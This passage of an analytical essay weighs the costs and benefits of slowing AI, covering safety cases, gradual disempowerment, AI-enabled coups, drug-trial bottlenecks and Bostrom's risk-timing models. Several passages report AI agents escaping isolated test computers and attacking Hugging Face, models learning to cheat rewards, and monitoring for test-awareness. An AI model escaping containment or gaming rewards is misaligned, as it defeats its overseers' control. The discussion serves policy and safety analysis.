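Developers would accept the average safety tax of 27.5%. But the tax peaks for systems moderately better than experts, so developers will build unsafe ones at that stage, and the lower tax on later systems may come too late. Society could do safety research beforehand to lower the peak, use law to make developers accept a higher tax, or stay with systems that match experts until safer methods are ready. Waiting would give up less benefit than it seems to if those systems can do much of the research.

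Nobody knows when the tax will peak, or whether it will keep rising. The hope that it falls depends on AI doing safety research that people can trust, and that research becomes harder to trust if models also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's November statement allows for this possibility. It says that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and it proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

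### Making the case before training

Some industries already require a company to argue that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a nuclear plant, the company might claim that the core can't overheat, break this into smaller claims about pumps and sensors, and attach test results to each one.

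In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. The requirement would apply before the model is finished, much earlier than a pre-release check. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November, it said it had introduced them into its own process.

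The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up practice tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and keep records that agents can't alter. They would track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop if the rate goes above a set level. The automated graders that assign rewards would not see the model's reasoning, because penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out. The guidelines don't cover employees' or customers' use of the model after training.

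A safety case is only as good as the evidence behind it. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers it used in July and considered them sound, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Someone writing a safety case before late May, when an agent first got online, could have honestly claimed that the agents had no way out. A better safety case would have assumed that they might get out and shown what would then stop them, which is roughly the approach OpenAI says it takes now.

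The developer also writes its own case, and a great deal of its money depends on the answer. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations deep access to its models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. Thezvi, a frequent critic of AI companies, doubts that the proposals are enough but thinks fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement.

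OpenAI wants something like this to apply to everyone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. This is a sensible place to start, since most other evidence about a model's behaviour depends on monitoring it. Developers would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

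### When the systems work and people lose influence

Suppose all of this succeeds and every AI system does what its owner intends. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose control of their future. Their argument is a chain:

1. AI does more and more of the work that people do now, in companies, government offices, armies and the arts, because it is cheaper or better.
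2. Institutions then need people less. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue, for instance, comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, which gives the government a reason to keep people educated, healthy and in work. A government that lived on taxes from data centres would have less reason to.
3. People lose the means to steer these institutions. A strike has no force if nobody needs the workers, and soldiers who no longer serve can't refuse an order.

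People would still have votes, but losing influence in one area could weaken their influence in another. Companies that no longer pay wages could spend the money on lobbying, and AI-written news and entertainment could change what voters ask for. Each decision along the way would look reasonable to the person making it. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to drive this process even if alignment is solved, because giving AI more autonomy and authority is locally effective.

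This harm is hard to separate from the benefit because the same act causes both. When an insurer replaces 100 clerks with AI, its customers pay less because the insurer no longer has to pay the clerks, and the clerks lose their bargaining power for the same reason. The insurer could keep the clerks, but then its customers would lose the saving. If keeping them is the only remedy, it is an example of the throttle described at the start of this discussion, where people avoid harm only by giving up benefit in proportion.

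Oil states are a partial test of the argument. Many governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need for people if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it tests only part of the argument.

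A more direct objection is that retired people do little paid work, yet are among the most influential voters in many democracies because they have savings, time and legal protection. On this view, people need rights and property more than they need jobs. The reply is that retired people live in societies that other people run. Their children pay the taxes and serve in the police, and would object if a government stopped paying pensions.

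Another objection is that well-aligned AI would help. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, people would learn early that they were losing influence and could organise to stop it. This would probably help with problems that people fail to notice, but it would help less with a race that everyone can see and nobody can leave, such as the one between the insurer and its rivals. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, laws may also catch up.

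The first two links in the chain seem plausible if AI really can do most jobs. The last is much less certain. Nobody has seen a democracy that didn't need most of its people, so we can't tell from history whether one would survive.

### When a few people take power

The loss of influence could also be sudden and deliberate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, points out that anyone who seizes power has so far needed a lot of help. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI soldiers and officials might not face such refusals.

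Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into a model, and those loyalties would spread into the government offices and armies that use it. A small group with sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design could outmatch everyone else.

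Ordinary safeguards against misuse don't prevent a coup by the people who control them. Good alignment can even make such a coup easier, since a usurper needs an army that obeys perfectly. The benefit and the harm are again closely linked, because replacing troops with AI may save money and soldiers' lives but also removes the people who might have refused to take part.

The danger may be some way off, because armies buy equipment slowly, today's AI can't hold a street or guard a building, and a would-be dictator's rivals would have AI too. People are also a less dependable check than the Soviet example suggests, since many coups succeed because soldiers obey. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, but only if it refused even its owner's and the owner couldn't retrain it.

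### Ownership, law and checks on power

Even when a model's use can't be split into a good part and a bad part, people can still change who benefits from it and who controls it. That may work better than just slowing AI down. For example, an insurer could replace its clerks with a model and the clerks could own a share of the company.

Alaska has tried a small version of this. It invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. A dividend gives people power as well as income only if they can stop the government from taking it away. Shares that people own individually would be harder for the government to take, although poorer owners might soon sell them.

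Kulveit and colleagues also want governments to track how much influence people still have, tax AI work to fund support for people, and reserve some important decisions for humans. For example, a law might require a human judge for prison sentences. Reserving such decisions sacrifices speed only in a few areas where people particularly need control, so it should sacrifice far less than a general limit on AI. The rule could fail if the judge simply signs whatever the AI recommends.

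To guard against seizures of power, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. Governments could buy AI from more than one company, and legislatures and courts could have systems as good as the executive's. Each measure would restore, in some form, a would-be ruler's need for many other people's help to take control.

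Some of these remedies work against other safeguards. Wider access makes a coup harder but also makes misuse easier. In its November statement, OpenAI credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of one decision after another. A regulated monopoly could slow that process, but whoever controlled it would be best placed to seize power.

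## What is lost by waiting?

Safety research, new laws and repairs to old software all take time. Developers could allow more time for them by *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. What people would lose depends on what the delay affects. It could affect the use of existing models, for example to help a hospital read scans. It could also affect the improvements that the next model or two would bring, or the very large gains that people expect from far stronger systems, such as cures for most cancers.

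Slowing the development of frontier models does not have to delay the use of existing ones. A hospital can install last year's software even if no one is training a new model. Slower development would still delay some uses, because new models often make older abilities cheaper. Developers can also delay some uses of a model while continuing to develop new ones, as Anthropic did when it blocked most biology questions on Fable 5.

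### A century of biology in a decade

The largest hopes depend on systems that don't exist yet. Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies.

Amodei claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AI systems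 could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that this would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and social customs restrict what researchers can do, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found this too cautious, seeing no reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best humans. Amodei also expects it to keep improving, but he thinks these limits will increasingly determine how fast science moves.

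### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has more reason than most people to hope that Amodei is right. She carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer by age 40 to one in four, and she had her ovaries removed at 35 because of it. Amodei was also her mentor when she was a student. But in a June 2026 article in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she wrote that she was hoping for delays.

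Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and programming. Data on cancer are finite and come from slow experiments and trials, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks people make too little use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development, and some programs already match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. She would welcome stronger AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but she thinks it is arriving too fast for institutions to manage its other effects.

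Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains why AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat. AlphaFold relied on decades of clean protein data, and nothing comparable exists for cancer, which is really more than 200 diseases. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills the cell, so researchers can't watch it evolve.

These are good reasons to doubt a quick cure, but they don't fully answer Amodei. He imagines AI running experiments and inventing new ways to measure things, as well as analysing old data. If current models are underused, people could gain a lot without better ones, but better ones might still add a great deal. Pierson's point about trials is harder to answer, because even a perfect drug has to be tested in people.

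### Fast discovery, slow testing

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. The seven is realistic, since Amodei puts the typical time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. If AI makes discovery *a* times as fast and testing *b* times as fast, the total is

5/a + 7/b years.

| What AI speeds up | Discovery | Testing | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
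| Nothing | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | none |
| Discovery, tenfold | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 times |
| Discovery, to an instant | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 times |
| Discovery tenfold, testing twofold | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 times |
| Discovery tenfold, testing sevenfold | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 times |

Once discovery is ten times as fast, making it instant saves only another six months, whereas halving testing time saves three and a half years.

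The table shows how long one drug takes, but AI could also increase the number of drugs. Amodei's forecast relies heavily on many projects running in parallel. If laboratories found ten times as many candidates and tested them all at once, patients might get ten times as many new drugs, even if each still took 7.5 years. That would require far more clinics, volunteers and reviewers. Amodei warns that without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* similarly gives the number of experiments that people can run as the most likely limit on automated science.

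Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI improved the drugs enough to raise that to 30%, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs, though none would arrive sooner.

### Could AI shorten the trials?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many people. He cites the Covid vaccines as very effective products that won approval quickly. He also suggests that AI could predict which doses are toxic, replace some animal tests, and simulate part of the comparison group so that trials need fewer volunteers. In an interview, he speculated that trials might eventually take a year, as in the last row of the table.

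In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good rat model for it, and 83.7% of late-stage trials succeed, against an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, which suggests that better candidates are not enough. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to wait for enough fractures to happen, which typically means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

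One solution is a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Amodei and Teslo both want more surrogates, and AI could help find them. But showing that a surrogate predicts the real outcome still requires data from trials that ran long enough to observe that outcome. Getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, which Teslo blames more on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process than on a lack of scientific ability.

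How much AI can shorten trials therefore depends on the disease. A trial can show within weeks that a very effective drug for an infection works, so a large speed-up is plausible. Without a good surrogate endpoint, it might take decades to show that a drug slows ageing, however cleverly the drug was designed.

Regulators could also shorten trials without stronger AI. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only needs to be notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there start getting the drugs in about half the time it takes in the United States. Regulators could go too far, particularly if they accept simulations in place of patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that they still require a randomised trial whenever nothing else can settle the uncertainty, and that developers check their models against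 what happens to real patients, not just against other models.

### What AI has delivered so far

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment. It beat a rival drug in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

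AI had a larger role in rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein the drug targets and the drug molecule itself. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) describes a trial with 71 patients. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the trial was short and each group was small. A late-stage trial, which should be much more informative, began in July 2026.

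China has gone further and conditionally approved Mprosevir, an AI-assisted Covid-19 drug. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that only three and a half years passed between finding the candidate and finishing the trials. After a conventional method had searched 49 billion molecules, AI narrowed more than 100 promising ones to nine in days, which is its best-documented contribution. Covid-19 also suits fast trials, since most patients recover or get worse within weeks.

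Zasocitinib and rentosertib both entered human trials before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so neither needed the newest models. This is weaker evidence against the value of new models than it may appear, because a drug designed with a 2026 model would still be years from approval, and any AI-designed drug already on the market would reflect the AI of several years ago.

Mythos 5.1's protein designs and OpenAI's mathematical proofs are better evidence that new models matter, though the designs are only an early step towards developing drugs. In a post that Transformer quotes, Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered" on their big promises to benefit the world.

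The most detailed evidence on productivity is about software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared people who had just adopted an AI tool with similarly active people a year earlier. The study was not randomised, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the tools arrived.

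| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Newer tools did help. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Adding agents that write code with the programmer, and then agents that work alone, brought the total increases to those in the table. More new apps appeared in app stores, but the total use of new apps there did not rise. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves, so it may miss some of the benefit.

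Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review and release the code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If A is the amount of AI-written code, H is human effort and both count equally (a simplifying assumption), output at one stage is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

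Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and making A unlimited raises it by only 26%. As with drugs, further speeding up the fast part soon stops helping, and the larger gains come from speeding up the slow part. A future model that could review code reliably might do that.

### What a year's delay would cost

Delaying the use of existing models by a year would deprive people of a year of benefits. For example, if a scan-reading program would catch 1,000 cancers earlier each year, a year's delay would mean 1,000 later diagnoses. These are the most certain losses from waiting, and they may be large because so much of the adoption is still to come. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned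 their factories around it. Slowing the development of new models would still leave hospitals and companies free to redesign their work around the models they have.

Delaying the next improvements probably sacrifices less in the short run, at least in software. The gain in releases rose from 10% to 30% over three generations of coding tools, in roughly three or four years. At that pace, programmers who use these tools would miss out on about five to seven percentage points in a year without better ones. The loss could be much greater in a field where the next model crosses an important threshold, as may be happening in protein design.

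The loss from delaying far stronger systems is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a drug project starting today needs five years of discovery and seven of testing. AI that makes discovery ten times as fast would cut the total to 7.5 years. If that AI arrives a year late, the team does one year of ordinary work and finishes the remaining four years' worth in 0.4 years. With testing, the total is 8.4 years, so the drug arrives about 11 months later. Slow trials limit how much AI can help, but they offset the delay only if the drug would have had to wait for testing anyway. A drug already in trials would arrive no later unless the AI could also speed up testing.

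The total loss depends on whether Amodei or Pierson is closer to the truth. On Amodei's forecast, medicine would make about ten years of progress each year, or 50 in five years. If AI were delayed by a year, medicine would make one ordinary year of progress and then 40 more, for a total of 41, which is nine years less. If AI made medicine progress only 1.6 times as fast, the same delay would leave it about seven months behind.

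Governments could make up some of this loss by reforming trials. If they cut a year from testing, the drug in the example would arrive after 7.4 years despite the delay, and patients waiting for drugs developed without AI would benefit too. Governments could make the same reform without slowing AI, so a pause would still delay some drugs. But the reform would bring some cures sooner without requiring more dangerous AI systems.

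## How much risk or delay is worth accepting?

Faster trials and wider use of existing models would bring some benefits at little risk, but the largest hoped-for benefits depend on much stronger systems. If those systems carry some risk of catastrophe whatever developers do, people have to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait for it to fall. Published answers differ enormously, mostly because they rest on different choices about whom to count and what to value.

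### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

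(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under these assumptions. He does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and he says that even his fuller models don't by themselves support any policy. This first model treats ten extra years as equally valuable to someone who would otherwise live to 30 and someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. It also leaves out who gains and who loses, and the option of launching later, once the system is safer.

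### How long to wait

People who wait for a safer launch may die before it happens. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the proportional rate at which safety work reduces P, and m the yearly chance that a person dies of something else. To benefit, a person has to live until the launch and the launch has to succeed. Waiting lowers the first chance at the rate m and raises the second at the rate rP/(1 − P), so it pays to wait while

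rP/(1 − P) > m.

Someone with an average of 40 years left to live has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If safety work cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth each year, the gain from waiting another year equals the loss when that risk is 20%. Waiting then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but the person also has a 2% chance of dying that year and missing the benefits AI would have brought (2.5% × 80%). If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9 years to fall to 20%.

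This simplified rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch. Bostrom's formula includes them and gives 9.4 years for the same case. The results are close because 40 years is short compared with 1,400. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is zero under the simplified rule and eight months under Bostrom's formula.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The last column, calculated from his formula, is the risk that remains when waiting is no longer worthwhile.

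| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | Unchanged |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

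Long waits make sense only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. More disturbingly, the last column shows that when safety improves by 1% a year, someone following this model would launch a system with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then changes what the years are worth. Discounting means counting a year of life for less the further away it is, which makes centuries of extra life less of a reason to hurry. If life after the launch is also much better than life now, waiting becomes more costly again. Diminishing value means that each extra year adds less than the one before, so people are less willing to gamble the years they already have. These are his results when the risk starts at 50%:

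| What the model assumes | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years |
| Years count 3% less for each year of delay | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

If safety improves by 10% a year, these changes shift the best launch date by only a few years, but if it improves by 1% a year, they can shift it from now to a generation away. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth or how to measure the rate of improvement.

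Even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify an immediate launch. With the 3% discount and risk falling by 10% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is still to wait until the risk is down to about 34%. A better future makes it more important to live to see it, and people can miss it by dying in a failed launch as well as by dying of old age before a successful one.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. He therefore often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before wide deployment. This assumes that a finished system is safe to keep and study. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of testing, so some of the risk may come before the pause can help.

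A pause also gives time for tests. In one of his models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. If that risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time. A system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. Such crude tests can stop a very dangerous system, though they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even with these tests, it is better to decide when to launch based on the results than to fix a date in advance.

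### Counting future generations

The timing rule leads to a much longer wait if the aim is for humanity to survive. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that has the same form, except that m is the yearly chance of humanity being wiped out by something other than AI. If that chance is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes 39 years instead of 9. The difference comes entirely from m, which is lower here because humanity can outlast the deaths of all its present members.

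In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each might support 10 billion people. Every second's delay in settling them would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1% of what humanity could achieve. For someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

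The simple timing rule gives the corresponding figure for people alive today. If safety work cuts the risk of a launch from 20% to 19%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, which is worth a delay of about six months at a death rate of 2.5% a year. Under both views, reducing the risk by a percentage point is worth some delay, but the length of that delay differs by a factor of 20 million.

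Some people who favour faster development reply that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the planet lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation and settle the stars. The deaths of 8 billion people would still be terrible, but 10²³ future lives need not be lost. On this view, it makes sense to compare the number of people AI might kill with the number it might save.

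The reply reduces 10 million years to an ordinary delay only if a future run by AI would be almost as valuable as a human one. If it were worth half as much, avoiding a percentage point of risk would still justify a delay of 5 million years. For that delay to fall to ten years, the AI future would have to be worth 99.9999% as much. Few people could be confident of that, particularly as nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious.

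A stronger reply is that nobody can predict what a delay now would do to the world in a million years. Someone who therefore gives each future year 1% less weight than the year before would wait only about a year to reduce the risk by one percentage point, however many people might live later. The 10-million-year figure depends on giving the distant future the same weight as the present. Someone can reject that assumption and still care about their grandchildren, which can justify waiting much longer than six months.

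### More wealth or more years

AI might make people much richer without making them live much longer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction that greater wealth could justify. He imagines a planner who can run AI for as long as seems worthwhile. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. When the planner switches it off, both the growth and the risk stop.

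At present incomes, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner should keep going until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

which here means until the ratio on the left has risen from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people already have most of what money can buy, and so have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *relative risk aversion*. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less, and there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed.

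| Relative risk aversion | How long the planner uses AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

The planner in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, while the planner in the second row stops after less than five years. The second planner would not take a single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, none of these planners would start, because the ratio of growth to risk would be 5, below the 6 that a year of life is already worth.

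*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar result from a model where the yearly risk rises towards a limit as the economy grows. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Diminishing value matters far more here than in Bostrom's models because he mainly counts years of life. A second car adds less to most people's lives than the first, but a healthy year at 90 may be worth nearly as much as one at 50. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner also accepts much more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI keeping people alive. Because clinical trials are slow, that case is weaker for the next few AI models than for much stronger ones.

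### Risk from time and risk from progress

Jones's planner faces no risk of extinction once AI is switched off, but in reality humanity would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of danger. *State risk* builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, so delay increases it. *Step risk* comes from a single event, such as creating the first superintelligence, and waiting doesn't add to it.

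The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this kind of reasoning in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, faster progress means spending less time at the dangerous levels. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. The yearly risk may rise at first and later fall, like pollution in many industrialising countries. Faster growth can therefore raise the risk this decade and still improve the odds of long-term survival.

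An example shows when this argument works. Suppose humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until the launch of a superintelligence that removes the danger.

| | 20-year course | 10-year course |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the period | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that the launch succeeds | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of both | 74% | 72% |

Ten fewer years of safety work double the risk at launch, and the added risk slightly outweighs the faster course's benefit of a shorter period of danger. If the launch were equally safe on both courses, the faster one would clearly be better.

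Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed can add to risk directly, but they think the effect would have to be quite extreme to reverse their conclusion. For AI, the effect may well be that extreme. Their argument also needs governments to spend the new wealth on safety, which richer governments might not do. The argument is most persuasive for dangers that exist anyway, such as nuclear war, and least persuasive when rapid AI progress is itself the main danger.

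### A gamble that people share

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery fails in one respect, because a patient normally chooses whether to have the operation, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they agreed to it.

One of Häggström's main objections in *Full speed ahead!* is that the paper doesn't mention consent, an omission that alarms him. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also guesses, without survey data, that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

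A majority vote would still impose the gamble on a minority, and a ban would take the chance away from dying patients who wanted it, so neither choice can have everyone's consent. But many people see a moral difference between failing to save someone from old age and exposing that person to a new danger, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves that difference out.

People also have different amounts to lose. For someone with ten years left, m is about 10% and the simple rule favours launching at a risk of 50%, while for someone with 60 years left it favours waiting until the risk is 14%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would mean launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This holds only if they share in the benefits, since the poor would run the same risk for a much smaller reward if the new medicine went mainly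 to the rich.

Online commentators raised a harsher version of the problem. Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also represent the share of humanity expected to die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would therefore score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, and the second seems even worse because humanity would probably not survive it.

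Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out distribution and that he never meant it to show such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. Some people also care about equal outcomes, and a disaster that spares only a few is very unequal. These answers are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that his models don't contain.

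Many commentators, like Häggström, objected that besides long lives for themselves, people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. He said he doesn't fully endorse the view that only existing people matter, but was working out its implications because it might be part of a more complex view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. The critics replied that giving future people little weight is very different from not caring whether there are any.

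The critics' point matters because even a modest concern for the future greatly changes the result. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. By Bostrom's formula, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. People alive today would lose fairly little by waiting somewhat longer than is best for them personally, and the delay would remove much of the danger.

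His models also assume that failure means death. Some commentators feared that a few people might use obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently, which could be worse than dying. This could happen even after a launch that Bostrom would count as successful, so a risk figure based only on extinction would leave it out.

### If safety were cheap

These disagreements matter most when safety is expensive. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. He still wanted to accept 9% yearly growth instead of 10% and "buy insurance against all of these risks". After ten years, an economy growing at 9% would be about 9% smaller than one growing at 10%, and would take about one more year to reach the same size.

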